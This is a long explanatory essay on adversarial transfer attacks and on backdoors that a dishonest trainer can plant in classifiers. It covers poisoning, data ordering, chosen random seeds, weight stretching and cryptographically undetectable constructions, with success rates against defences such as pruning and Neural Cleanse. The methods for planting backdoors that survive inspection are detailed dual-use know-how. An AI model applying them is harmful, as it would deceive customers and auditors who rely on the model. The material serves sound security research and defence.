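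Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the transfer rate.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
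| General type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Having the target model's training data increased the transfer rate of CW-EOT attacks by about as much as the average transfer rate itself. It helped AutoAttack only slightly, and knowing the architecture helped AutoAttack seven times as much.

Even the figure of 19 points probably overstates what a trainer gains by remembering particular examples. Each training set in this comparison contained a different kind of fake, such as swapped faces or faces with altered expressions and movements. A surrogate with "different" data was therefore never trained on the kind of fake that the target was trained to detect. An outsider who collected new examples of that kind would probably get part of the benefit without any of the victim's images.

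An outsider can also make up for poor knowledge by using many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of the target's fake images. They counted an image as a success if any of the altered versions from the remaining surrogates fooled the target, and the average success rate rose to 64.5%. This is an upper limit, because the attacker would have to know in advance which version works or submit up to 60 or 80 of them. Submitting that many may be practical against a website that checks uploaded pictures, but a bank would surely notice 60 versions of one loan application.

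How the attacker trains its surrogate may also matter. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to compare ordinary surrogates with surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made with the resistant surrogates lowered other networks' accuracy more than those made with the ordinary ones.

Among resistant surrogates, however, more resistance does not seem to improve transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they withstood white-box attack and picked one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between resistance and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could appear even if the two were unrelated. This does not contradict the earlier result,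 which compared resistant networks with ordinary ones rather than with each other. In either case, an outsider can train a resistant surrogate as easily as the firm can.

### What an outsider can use instead

An outsider without the bank's records has three main alternatives: fresh samples from the same population, public data on a similar task, and the outputs of the bank's model.

Fresh samples can work almost as well as the original training data when the task is simple. Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits, and the attacks still transferred. When they cut the surrogates' data to 1,180 digits, the simpler surrogates still did about as much damage. They conclude that an attacker needs only a small amount of data similar to the victim's. But results from Richards and colleagues suggest that the victim's own training images work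 better than fresh ones for Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

Public data is a less reliable substitute because it may come from a different population. Loan records from another country may use other currencies, credit rules and categories, so a surrogate trained on them may learn which changes affect a different bank's decisions. The search-engine experiment is only a mild test of this problem, since Bing and Google pictures of cats probably differ less than two countries' loan records.

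Query answers differ from both because they describe the target itself. The label on an old loan record is the true outcome, but an attacker wants to imitate the bank's model, including its mistakes. Rashid and Such (2023) compared the two kinds of information in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They attacked Android and Windows malware detectors, many of which switched between several models or replaced them to confuse attackers.

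One attacker had the detectors' training data, roughly 7,000 to 25,000 programs depending on the dataset, while the other had only the detectors' answers for about 1,400 to 1,500 programs. Each attacker trained four surrogate models of different types and submitted only altered malware that fooled at least three of the four.

Neither the training data nor query answers were always more useful to an attacker. On the Windows dataset, where attackers could add features to a program but not remove any, the attacker with the training data got more than 95% of its submissions past the weaker detectors, while the attacker with query answers never got more than 53% past any detector. But against detectors that changed their behaviour more, Rashid and Such found the training data less useful than they had expected. They suggest that surrogates built from query answers had learned the behaviour of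 the defence as a whole, and that surrogates built from the larger training sets may have overfitted.

On the two Android datasets, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time with only two queried programs of each class. With over 100, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against most detectors.

Training data can also help an attacker that uses no surrogate. Rashid and Such added features of harmless programs to malware, querying the detector after each addition until it classified the malware as harmless. An attacker without the data added features in random order, while one with the data began with the features most common among harmless programs.

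| Dataset | Random order | Most common features first |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 72% | 84.6% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 69% | 91% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 90.3% | 79.6% |

Knowing the training data raised the average success rate on two datasets and lowered it on the third. On the Windows dataset, it also cut the number of queries by 44%. An attacker could probably get similar statistics from any large collection of harmless programs, so this benefit does not require the victim's own data.

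A trainer with the training records can prepare its attack without querying the model. This matters because the model's owner can see queries, limit them and look for suspicious patterns. A bank that answers each application once, after checking the applicant's identity, would be hard to query 1,500 times.

### When the trainer's memory is worth most

The records should be most useful when outsiders can neither collect similar data nor query the model. Richards and colleagues give an example in which outsiders cannot query the model. A hospital uses it to judge patients' pain from their faces, and someone seeking drugs might want to fool it. They write that such an attacker could realistically build their own dataset. But medicine has many ways of classifying pain, so the attacker would probably not know exactly which categories the model uses, whereas a contractor that trained it would.

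In all of these experiments, the attacker without the victim's data still had plenty of similar data or could query the model. None of them compared an attacker who had neither with a trainer who remembered the training data well, so we can only infer how much the records would help in that case. The gap could be much larger than the few points or the 19 points that Mamede and colleagues found.

If the training data is public, remembering it gives the trainer almost no advantage, because anyone can train the same surrogate. The trainer may still know which public dataset, architecture and pretrained model the victim used. In the deepfake experiment, knowing the architecture and pretraining, which a trainer can easily record, often helped more than knowing the data.

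The records also add almost nothing to an evasion attack once the weights are published. The deepfake attacks that used the weights already succeeded on almost every image, so better data could hardly improve them.

A firm that deleted the weights but kept the training records, code, settings and random numbers may be able to recover the weights by replaying the training run, as an auditor does under the OVIG scheme. Small numerical differences may remain, but the cosine between the gradients of two nearly identical models should be close to 1. With the records alone, the firm could get only a surrogate of uncertain quality. A contract that requires the firm to delete the weights therefore achieves little unless the firm also deletes the records or something else that the replay needs.

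## How a trainer can move the decision boundary

An active trainer does not have to search for inputs near the decision boundary, because it can bring the boundary close to every input. Suppose the bank's application form has a third field, $x_3$, for income from a grant scheme that closed years ago. The field is in units of \$10,000 like the others, and every applicant in the bank's records has 0 there. A dishonest firm gives this field a weight of −100, so that the model refuses when

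$$3x_1 + 4x_2 - 100x_3 - 10 > 0.$$

Every applicant with $x_3 = 0$ gets the same score as before, so the bank's accuracy test gives the same result. But if the applicant at $(4,3)$ reports \$1,500 of grant income, $x_3$ becomes 0.15, the score drops from 14 to −1, and the model approves.

The weights now have length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 100^2} \approx 100.1$ instead of 5. The applicant at $(4,3)$, who was 2.8 from the boundary, is now 0.14 from it. Everyone else's distance has shrunk by the same factor of 20. This helps even an attacker with one fixed application, who gained almost nothing from a list of easy records.

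Anyone who reads the three weights will notice the −100. A network with millions of weights is much harder to read. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some models, no efficient inspection can find the backdoor.

### Why spare capacity leaves room for a backdoor

The third weight has no effect on any real applicant, so the firm could choose it freely. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, built a theory on this idea. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which a model could give any combination of answers while still classifying real data correctly with probability 1. In their setting, the attacker adds mislabelled samples that carry a trigger (the change that activates the backdoor), and the learner picks the model with the fewest errors on the training set. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly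 when the capacity is at least 1. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

If a linear classifier has $d$ features but its real data vary in only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$, which is $3 - 2 = 1$ in the loan example. If $d$ is much larger than $s$, a randomly chosen direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to learn which features are unused in the data.

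A linear model has no spare capacity if the real data cover every part of a convex region, because any tilt of the boundary changes the answer for some real inputs. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. In an example from Manoj and Blum, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct rule switches its answer $s$ times, but the model can switch up to $d$ times. Each pair of spare switches lets the model give a wrong answer at a single point, which real data almost never hit, so its spare capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

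A capacity of 0 doesn't fully protect the bank, because the theorem only rules out backdoors that don't reduce accuracy. If one applicant in 1,000 had some grant income, the weight of −100 could change the answers for at most 0.1% of applicants, and the bank's test would probably miss the change.

### Adding or relabelling samples

The firm can produce such a weight in several ways, and changing the data requires the least control. It adds applications with some grant income and labels them as loans that turned out well. Ordinary training then makes the third weight negative. Anyone who supplies training data can do this, including one of several companies that train a model together.

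Gu and colleagues used this method in 2017, although they allowed their attacker to do much more. They first backdoored a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they checked was dark in every clean image, much as the third field is 0 for every real applicant. They added copies of training images with the bright pixel and a false label to the training set, and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of the images with the bright pixel got the false label.

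They then attacked a network that found and classified US traffic signs in photographs. They used stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers to make the network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

| Sticker | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
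| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A careful customer might have noticed a problem, though, because accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%. The average over all signs partly hid this drop.

The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. For a network that started from a model without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

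Gu and colleagues used many false samples, around 10% of the training set in one of their digit tests. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one false sample is enough in some models, even for an attacker who has seen none of the other training data. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one sample far out in that direction, with the label the attacker wants. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every real sample, so the real data hardly counteract the false sample. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the false sample to any input.

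For a linear classifier trained with a standard loss (the hinge loss), the false sample must have a length $r$ of more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $R$ is a limit on their length. The number $\tau$ limits the cosine of the angle between the false sample and any real one, and $C$ sets how much training cares about fitting the data rather than keeping the weights small. The attacker has to know $n$, $R$, $C$, the training algorithm and the range of the model's outputs.

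If no real sample uses the chosen direction, as with the third field, $\tau$ is 0 and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. The attack then always works, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned model gives the same answers on clean data as one trained without the poison.

But a single sample creates a much weaker backdoor than the firm's weight of −100. In the unused direction, training sets the size of the weight to $1/r$, which is below $\sqrt{C}$. With $C = 1$, the value Peinemann and colleagues used in their tests, the size is less than 1. If the rest of the loan model stayed the same, the applicant at $(4,3)$ would have to report more than \$140,000 of grant income instead of \$1,500. Repeating the false sample $k$ times raises the limit to $\sqrt{kC}$, so a weight of size 100 would take 10,000 copies.

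The proof also covers some neural networks, but under narrower conditions. The networks must use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and have very wide layers with no bias terms (the constants a layer normally adds). Training must change their random initial weights only slightly. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker also needs to know how quickly the network's output can change near the false sample.

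Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, five of them for classification. In all five, with one false sample among roughly 1,000 to 50,000 real ones, the model gave the attacker's answer for every test input with the trigger, and accuracy on clean data fell modestly or not at all. For CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the largest real image. They did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch the false sample or the trigger. A firm that runs the training itself can avoid filtering the training data, but the bank could still check the applications it receives.

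### Changing the procedure

A trainer that controls the training code can plant a backdoor without adding or relabelling any records. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the term "code poisoning" for attacks that change the training algorithm so that it produces a backdoored model from a harmless dataset.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues moved a network's decision boundary just by choosing which genuine images it saw and when. A batch affects the weights only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes them. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of falsely labelled images with the trigger would produce, then looks for a batch of genuine, correctly labelled images with a similar gradient and trains the network on that batch instead. The weights move almost as if the network had seen the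 falsely labelled images.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network. The trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and an attack succeeded if the network gave a triggered image the attacker's label. Ordinary poisoning with altered images succeeded more than 99% of the time. Attacks that used only genuine images succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker had white-box access to the network during training, and 68% when the attacker had to use a surrogate. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 1 percentage point of normal training. But the results varied a lot with the target label, and a trigger made of nine white lines never succeeded more than 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

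These backdoors required the attacker to repeat some images and leave out others. Shumailov and colleagues also showed the network every image exactly once per pass, in a harmful order. This sabotage cut accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%, a drop that any accuracy test would expose. They did not show that reordering alone can plant a backdoor.

### Choosing the random numbers

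Shumailov and colleagues compare training to cryptography because a rigged random number generator can undermine both. They recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness used to select the data.

In the loan example, the firm can plant the backdoor just by choosing the starting weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of the matching field in the record. The third field is 0 in every record, so training never changes the third weight. The firm can therefore start that weight at −100, run the agreed algorithm on the bank's untouched records, and deliver the backdoored model. An auditor who replayed the run from the same starting weights would get the same model and find no fault with the training.

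This version is crude because a starting weight of −100 looks nothing like an ordinary random draw, and many training procedures steadily shrink all weights, which would shrink this one too. A trainer that wants to avoid detection has to choose numbers that look random.

### Editing the weights

A trainer with full control can change the weights directly after training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* presents such an attack, which requires no training and no access to the training data. Gu and colleagues had already combined editing with poisoning. In their traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. Once the network was retrained for Swedish signs, this change lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs.

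*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither poisoned data nor an unused feature. It relies on the fact that a network that can tell two classes apart must represent them differently somewhere inside. Near its output, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, 512 in one of the paper's two networks and 768 in the other. The attacker collects these lists for images from two classes, such as two types of white blood cell, and fits a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, is the most direct route from one class to the other. The attacker keeps only the largest entries of the normal and scales the result to length 1, which gives the secret key $\nu$.

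The attacker then stretches the weights of that layer along $\nu$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights, the aim is to change their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction, from $\sigma^2 I$ to

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\theta$ is the strength of the stretch. The variance along $\nu$ rises to $\sigma^2 + \theta$, while in every direction at right angles to $\nu$ it stays at $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ and $\theta = 0.1$, for example, the weights spread about ten times as widely along $\nu$ as before. The formula is exact only for independent random weights. Trained weights are not independent, so Eggen and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the stretch still works.

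Finally, the attacker searches for a faint pattern that, when added to images of the first class, pushes them along $\nu$. The network now amplifies that push, and the image crosses into the second class. The attacker added the stretched layer before training and can merge it into the output layer afterwards. The customer then gets a network that has the expected structure and differs from the clean one only in its output layer.

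A trainer who moves the boundary uses the training inputs differently from a passive trainer who carries out an evasion attack. The attacker needs examples of the two classes, but these do not have to lie near the boundary or come from the customer's records. A modest number of images from a similar source is enough.

### How well the stretched weights work

Eggen and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet18, a common image network, and on a Vision Transformer, which has a very different design. They used CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, tested two pairs of classes for each network and dataset, and repeated every test ten times. Where a table cell has two figures, each is for one pair of classes. The success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the network put in the attacker's chosen class.

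| Network and images | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, blood cells | 19%, 49% | 96%, 90% | 98% | 98%, 97% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 64%, 33% | 90%, 93% | 94% | 89%, 91% |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 89%, 57% | 95%, 98% | 77% | 71%, 73% |
| ResNet18, tissue | 53%, 27% | 85%, 88% | 93% | 84%, 87% |
| Transformer, blood cells | 0%, 25% | 89%, 98% | 99% | 99%, 99% |
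| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 91%, 80% | 95%, 90% | 95% | 94%, 94% |
| Transformer, skin lesions | 88%, 52% | 99%, 97% | 75% | 76%, 76% |
| Transformer, tissue | 96%, 28% | 100%, 87% | 94% | 94%, 91% |

The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time in all 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for the Transformer, which lost less than half a percentage point on average. ResNet18 lost about 4 points on average and 9 in the worst case, enough for a customer with a firm accuracy target to reject the model. In the loan example, the third field did not reduce accuracy because no real applicant used it. Real images do vary along $\nu$, so stretching the weights in that direction also affects the model's answers on ordinary images.

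A stronger stretch makes this trade-off worse. In one test on blood cells, raising $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 24% to 97% without reducing accuracy. Raising it to 1 increased the success rate to 100% but cut accuracy from 98% to 81%.

The same trigger often fooled the clean network too. Stretching the weights raised the trigger's success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for ResNet18 and 37 for the Transformer, but by 6 points or fewer in three cases. These averages probably overstate the advantage over evasion, because Eggen and colleagues designed each trigger for the backdoored network. They did not measure how well a trigger designed for the clean network would work, and a passive trainer that kept the clean weights could design one.

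Eggen and colleagues also tried several defences that a customer could apply after delivery. Three of these alter the network. Pruning removes parts of it, clipping limits the size of its largest weights, and noise injection adds small random changes to all the weights. They applied each one until accuracy on clean images had fallen by about 5 points. The attack still succeeded in 44% to 100% of attempts after pruning, 35% to 100% after clipping and 55% to 100% after noise injection.

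They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model, but in some cases the defences removed most of its effect. For one pair of tissue types, clipping cut the backdoor's success rate on ResNet18 from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the same trigger in the clean network. For one pair of blood cell types, clipping and noise cut the rate from 90% to about 55%, compared with 49% in the clean network.

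Further training on clean data for five rounds, with or without pruning first, also left the success rate high. Eggen and colleagues accept that enough further training would remove the backdoor, but by then the customer would effectively be retraining the model. Two detection methods that try to reconstruct the trigger did no better. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that inputs can be moved into with unusually small changes, did not identify the attacker's class in any of the 16 cases. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, often also flagged classes the attacker had not targeted.

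It is not known whether a better inspection could find the stretched weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect this kind of tampering in simple networks with random weights and a random key. The proof does not apply here because these networks have trained weights and an inspector could estimate the key. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can tell a stretched network from a clean one. They limit the conjecture to customers who cannot train a clean model of their own for comparison.

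### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A customer who discovers the trigger might try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model to ignore it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can leave most of the problem in place. A network compresses its input, so many different pixel patterns can produce nearly the same internal representation. If poisoning has trained the network to react to a certain direction in that representation, any pattern that pushes an image in that direction may activate the backdoor.

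To find such patterns, they take the difference between the average internal representation of clean images and that of images with the original trigger, and use it as the backdoor direction. For each image, they then search for a small change that moves it in this direction and towards the attacker's class. These alternative triggers succeeded on 63% to 100% of images when each pixel could change by up to an eighth of its range. The tests covered poisoned networks of two designs, trained on three image datasets with four types of trigger.

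They also worked after repairs. Abad and colleagues applied two published repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks with each of the four types of trigger.

| Repair method | Original trigger still works | Alternative triggers work |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9% to 21% | 74% to 87% |
| NAD | 8% to 10% | 63% to 85% |

With ten classes, chance alone would give a success rate of about 10%, so both methods had almost completely disabled the original trigger in most cases. Retraining the networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels did not help much either. For three of the four types of trigger, a new search on the CIFAR-10 networks still succeeded more than 95% of the time, even with pixel changes a quarter as large.

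Some of the alternative triggers' success after repair may come from weaknesses that an honestly trained network would also have, rather than from the backdoor, because a small change designed for one image and one target class is also an ordinary adversarial example. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do nothing to clean networks, but they report no test of targeted attacks on clean networks. With the smaller pixel changes, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks for three of the four types of trigger.

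Attacks that accepted any wrong answer rarely ended in the backdoor's class. Most images were therefore probably not close to that class in the directions such an attack tries first, even though the trigger moved them into it. If a customer runs a standard evasion attack on a delivered network and sees no preference for any one class, the network may still contain a backdoor. In the loan example, by contrast, anyone with the weights would find the third field immediately, because it dominates the gradient.

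## Backdoors that inspection of the trained model cannot detect

The bank could search the delivered weights for a hidden backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a search can fail. Their proof covers only certain kinds of model and assumes that some mathematical problems are hard. Later researchers have extended the result, tested it in code and questioned how useful the hidden key is.

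### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be the honest training procedure that the bank ordered. Write (Backdoor, Activate) for the pair of procedures that makes up a backdoor. Backdoor takes the place of Train and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key $k$, and Activate uses the key to turn any input $x$ into an input $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') \neq \tilde h(x),$$

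where $\gamma$ is a fixed limit on the size of the change.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, the size of the problem. Suppose a test $T$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, and let $h$ be an honest classifier. The test's advantage is

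$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\bigr|.$$

A test that always reports a backdoor, or that decides by tossing a coin, has an advantage of 0. Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage of every efficient test to be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only query the model cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data cannot detect it.

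An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary data, since an accuracy test could otherwise distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Inputs that set off the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare among real applications. The definition is much stricter than the usual claim that an attack evades existing detectors, because it covers every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

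### Signatures hidden in the input

The construction for inspectors with only black-box access works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid for a message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

The firm treats each loan application as a message followed by a signature. The message might be the main facts about the applicant, and the signature might sit in the last digits of several amounts. The firm adds a signature check to the model. In an ordinary application those digits are not a valid signature, so the model answers as usual. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the model's answer with the one the firm wants. To get a customer that answer, the firm signs the main facts and writes the signature into the last digits.

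The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the tampered model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography needs at least this assumption.

The backdoor is also "non-replicable". A signature is valid only for its own message, so someone who has seen many cleaned applications still can't clean a new one, which prevents the firm's customers from setting up a rival service.

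An inspector who reads the weights may recognise the signature check but still could not produce an application that passes it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network of only four layers can check some signatures, so adding the check need not make a large network deeper. They do not prove that the check would go unnoticed in a large network, and they leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable to an inspector with white-box access.

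### A half turn in every cosine

To fool an inspector who sees everything, Goldwasser and colleagues use a training method called random Fourier features. The method draws $m$ random vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and $m$ random offsets $b_1,\dots,b_m$. Training never changes them. It only learns the output weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ of the classifier

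$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Each cosine is one feature of the input, and it repeats whenever $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ grows by a whole number. If that quantity grows by a whole number and a half, the feature changes sign, because

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)\bigr)=-\cos(2\pi t).$$

The dishonest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half for every $i$, where $k$ is the secret key. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding $k$ to the input. If one feature has $g_i\cdot x+b_i=0.1$ and $g_i\cdot k=3.5$, adding $k$ changes that feature from $\cos(36^\circ)\approx 0.81$ to $\cos(216^\circ)\approx -0.81$. All the other features change sign in the same way, so whatever output weights the training has learned, the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

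The inspector has to tell the tampered vectors from honest ones, which form a round cloud of points. The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who measures the points' positions along the key's direction can easily see the layers, but along almost any other direction the tampered vectors look like honest ones. Detecting such layers is a version of continuous learning with errors (CLWE). An efficient solution to CLWE would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

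Because the firm changes only the random draws, it could give the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on exactly the bank's records. Publishing the random numbers would not expose the firm either, because no efficient test can distinguish them from numbers drawn honestly. They serve the same purpose as the starting weight of −100 in the loan model, but they look ordinary. To prevent the attack, the bank would have to control the source of the random numbers.

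The key needs to change only a few fields. For an input with $d$ entries, it alters about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them, and the length of the change is at most $d^{\varepsilon}$, where the trainer can choose $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes. But the key is the same for every input, so a bank employee who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

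### Random networks with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give another white-box construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, again with random incoming weights. The trainer draws the weight vectors from a distribution with slightly more variance along one secret direction $v$. The covariance is $I+\theta vv^{\top}$, as in Eggen and colleagues' stretched layer, but here $v$ has only a few non-zero entries.

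Adding a multiple of $v$ to an input spreads out the values entering the ReLU units more than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. ReLU units turn negative values into zero, so a wider spread raises their average output. If the incoming values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. The key holder can therefore raise the network's output until the answer changes.

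An inspector would have to find out whether the weights have extra variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. This is the sparse principal component analysis (PCA) problem. PCA is the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It can detect the extra variance when that variance is large, but researchers know of no efficient method that can detect it when it is small enough.

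### The cosine construction in working code

The proofs did not show how easy these backdoors are to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software. Their main test model had 64 inputs, 10 of which the key changed, and 1,200 features. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor.

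The key changed the model's answer on 86.9% of inputs, although the proof implies that it should almost always do so. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a parameter that let $g_i\cdot k$ be too far from 1/2. When they tightened that parameter, the key changed the answer on 99.8% to 99.9% of inputs.

They then ran six statistical tests for differences between backdoored and clean models. Three compared the models' random vectors and three compared their answers, and none found a significant difference. The results were similar in nine other configurations, with up to 128 inputs and keys that changed up to 40 of them.

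These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. They check whether the individual numbers look normally distributed and whether the matrix as a whole has unusual directions of large variance, but none of them searches for the layers, which an inspector who knew the construction would look for. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no significant difference. This shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a backdoor. Collins and colleagues could have checked that by running the tests on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable.

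Collins and colleagues say that they did not test whether the underlying problem is hard, and that models this small may offer no cryptographic protection. They also did not test further training of the model, defences that add noise to the inputs, or an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They add that a bank that keeps its applications on file might notice the same change recurring in many of them, even if it finds nothing in the model.

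### What an outsider can do without the key

An undetectable backdoor is of little use if other people can attack the model just as well without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make this objection to the cosine construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed how well an outsider could attack the model, and report that an outsider who sees the model can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

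The cosine formula suggests why. Suppose someone without the key adds a change $\delta$ in a random direction. The correlation between a feature before and after the change is then, on average,

$$e^{-2\pi^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

For a change of length 0.5 this is about 0.007, so the new features are almost unrelated to the old ones and the new answer is close to a coin toss. The key in the main test by Collins and colleagues had length $2\sqrt{10}\approx 6.3$, more than twelve times as long. An outsider with the weights could try random changes of length 0.5 on their own copy of the model until one worked, which should take only a few attempts.

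The implementation results fit this explanation. Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which changed the answer on 48.9% of inputs. They treat this figure as the chance level, to show that their real key is special. But if every random change has about the same chance of working, an outsider who tries five of them will succeed about 97% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ instead of about $\sqrt d$. But $\sqrt d$ is an upper bound, from a theorem that most inputs to any classifier lie within roughly that distance of the decision boundary. A particular classifier's boundary can be much closer, as it seems to be in the cosine network.

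The objection does not affect the proof of undetectability. The key is also still of some use to an attacker who lacks the weights and has only one try. If the bank answers each application only once, a key that works 99.9% of the time is better than a 50% chance. But a trainer that kept the weights could attack this model about as well without planting a backdoor.

The signature construction does better because its non-replicability applies to outsiders. If honest training produced a model with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version would have one near every input, and nobody without the secret key could find any. Every search the bank ran would therefore greatly overestimate the boundary distance, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

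### A key that makes distant inputs look alike

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor and proved that its key gives the holder an advantage. The holder can make a large change to the input that leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas the backdoors described so far use a small change to alter the answer.

Their proof covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
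- The remaining layers, written as a function $g$, may neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The network computes $M(x)=g(Ax)$. The key is a vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and for which $Az$ is extremely close to zero. For any input $x$,

$$M(x+z)=g(Ax+Az)\approx g(Ax)=M(x).$$

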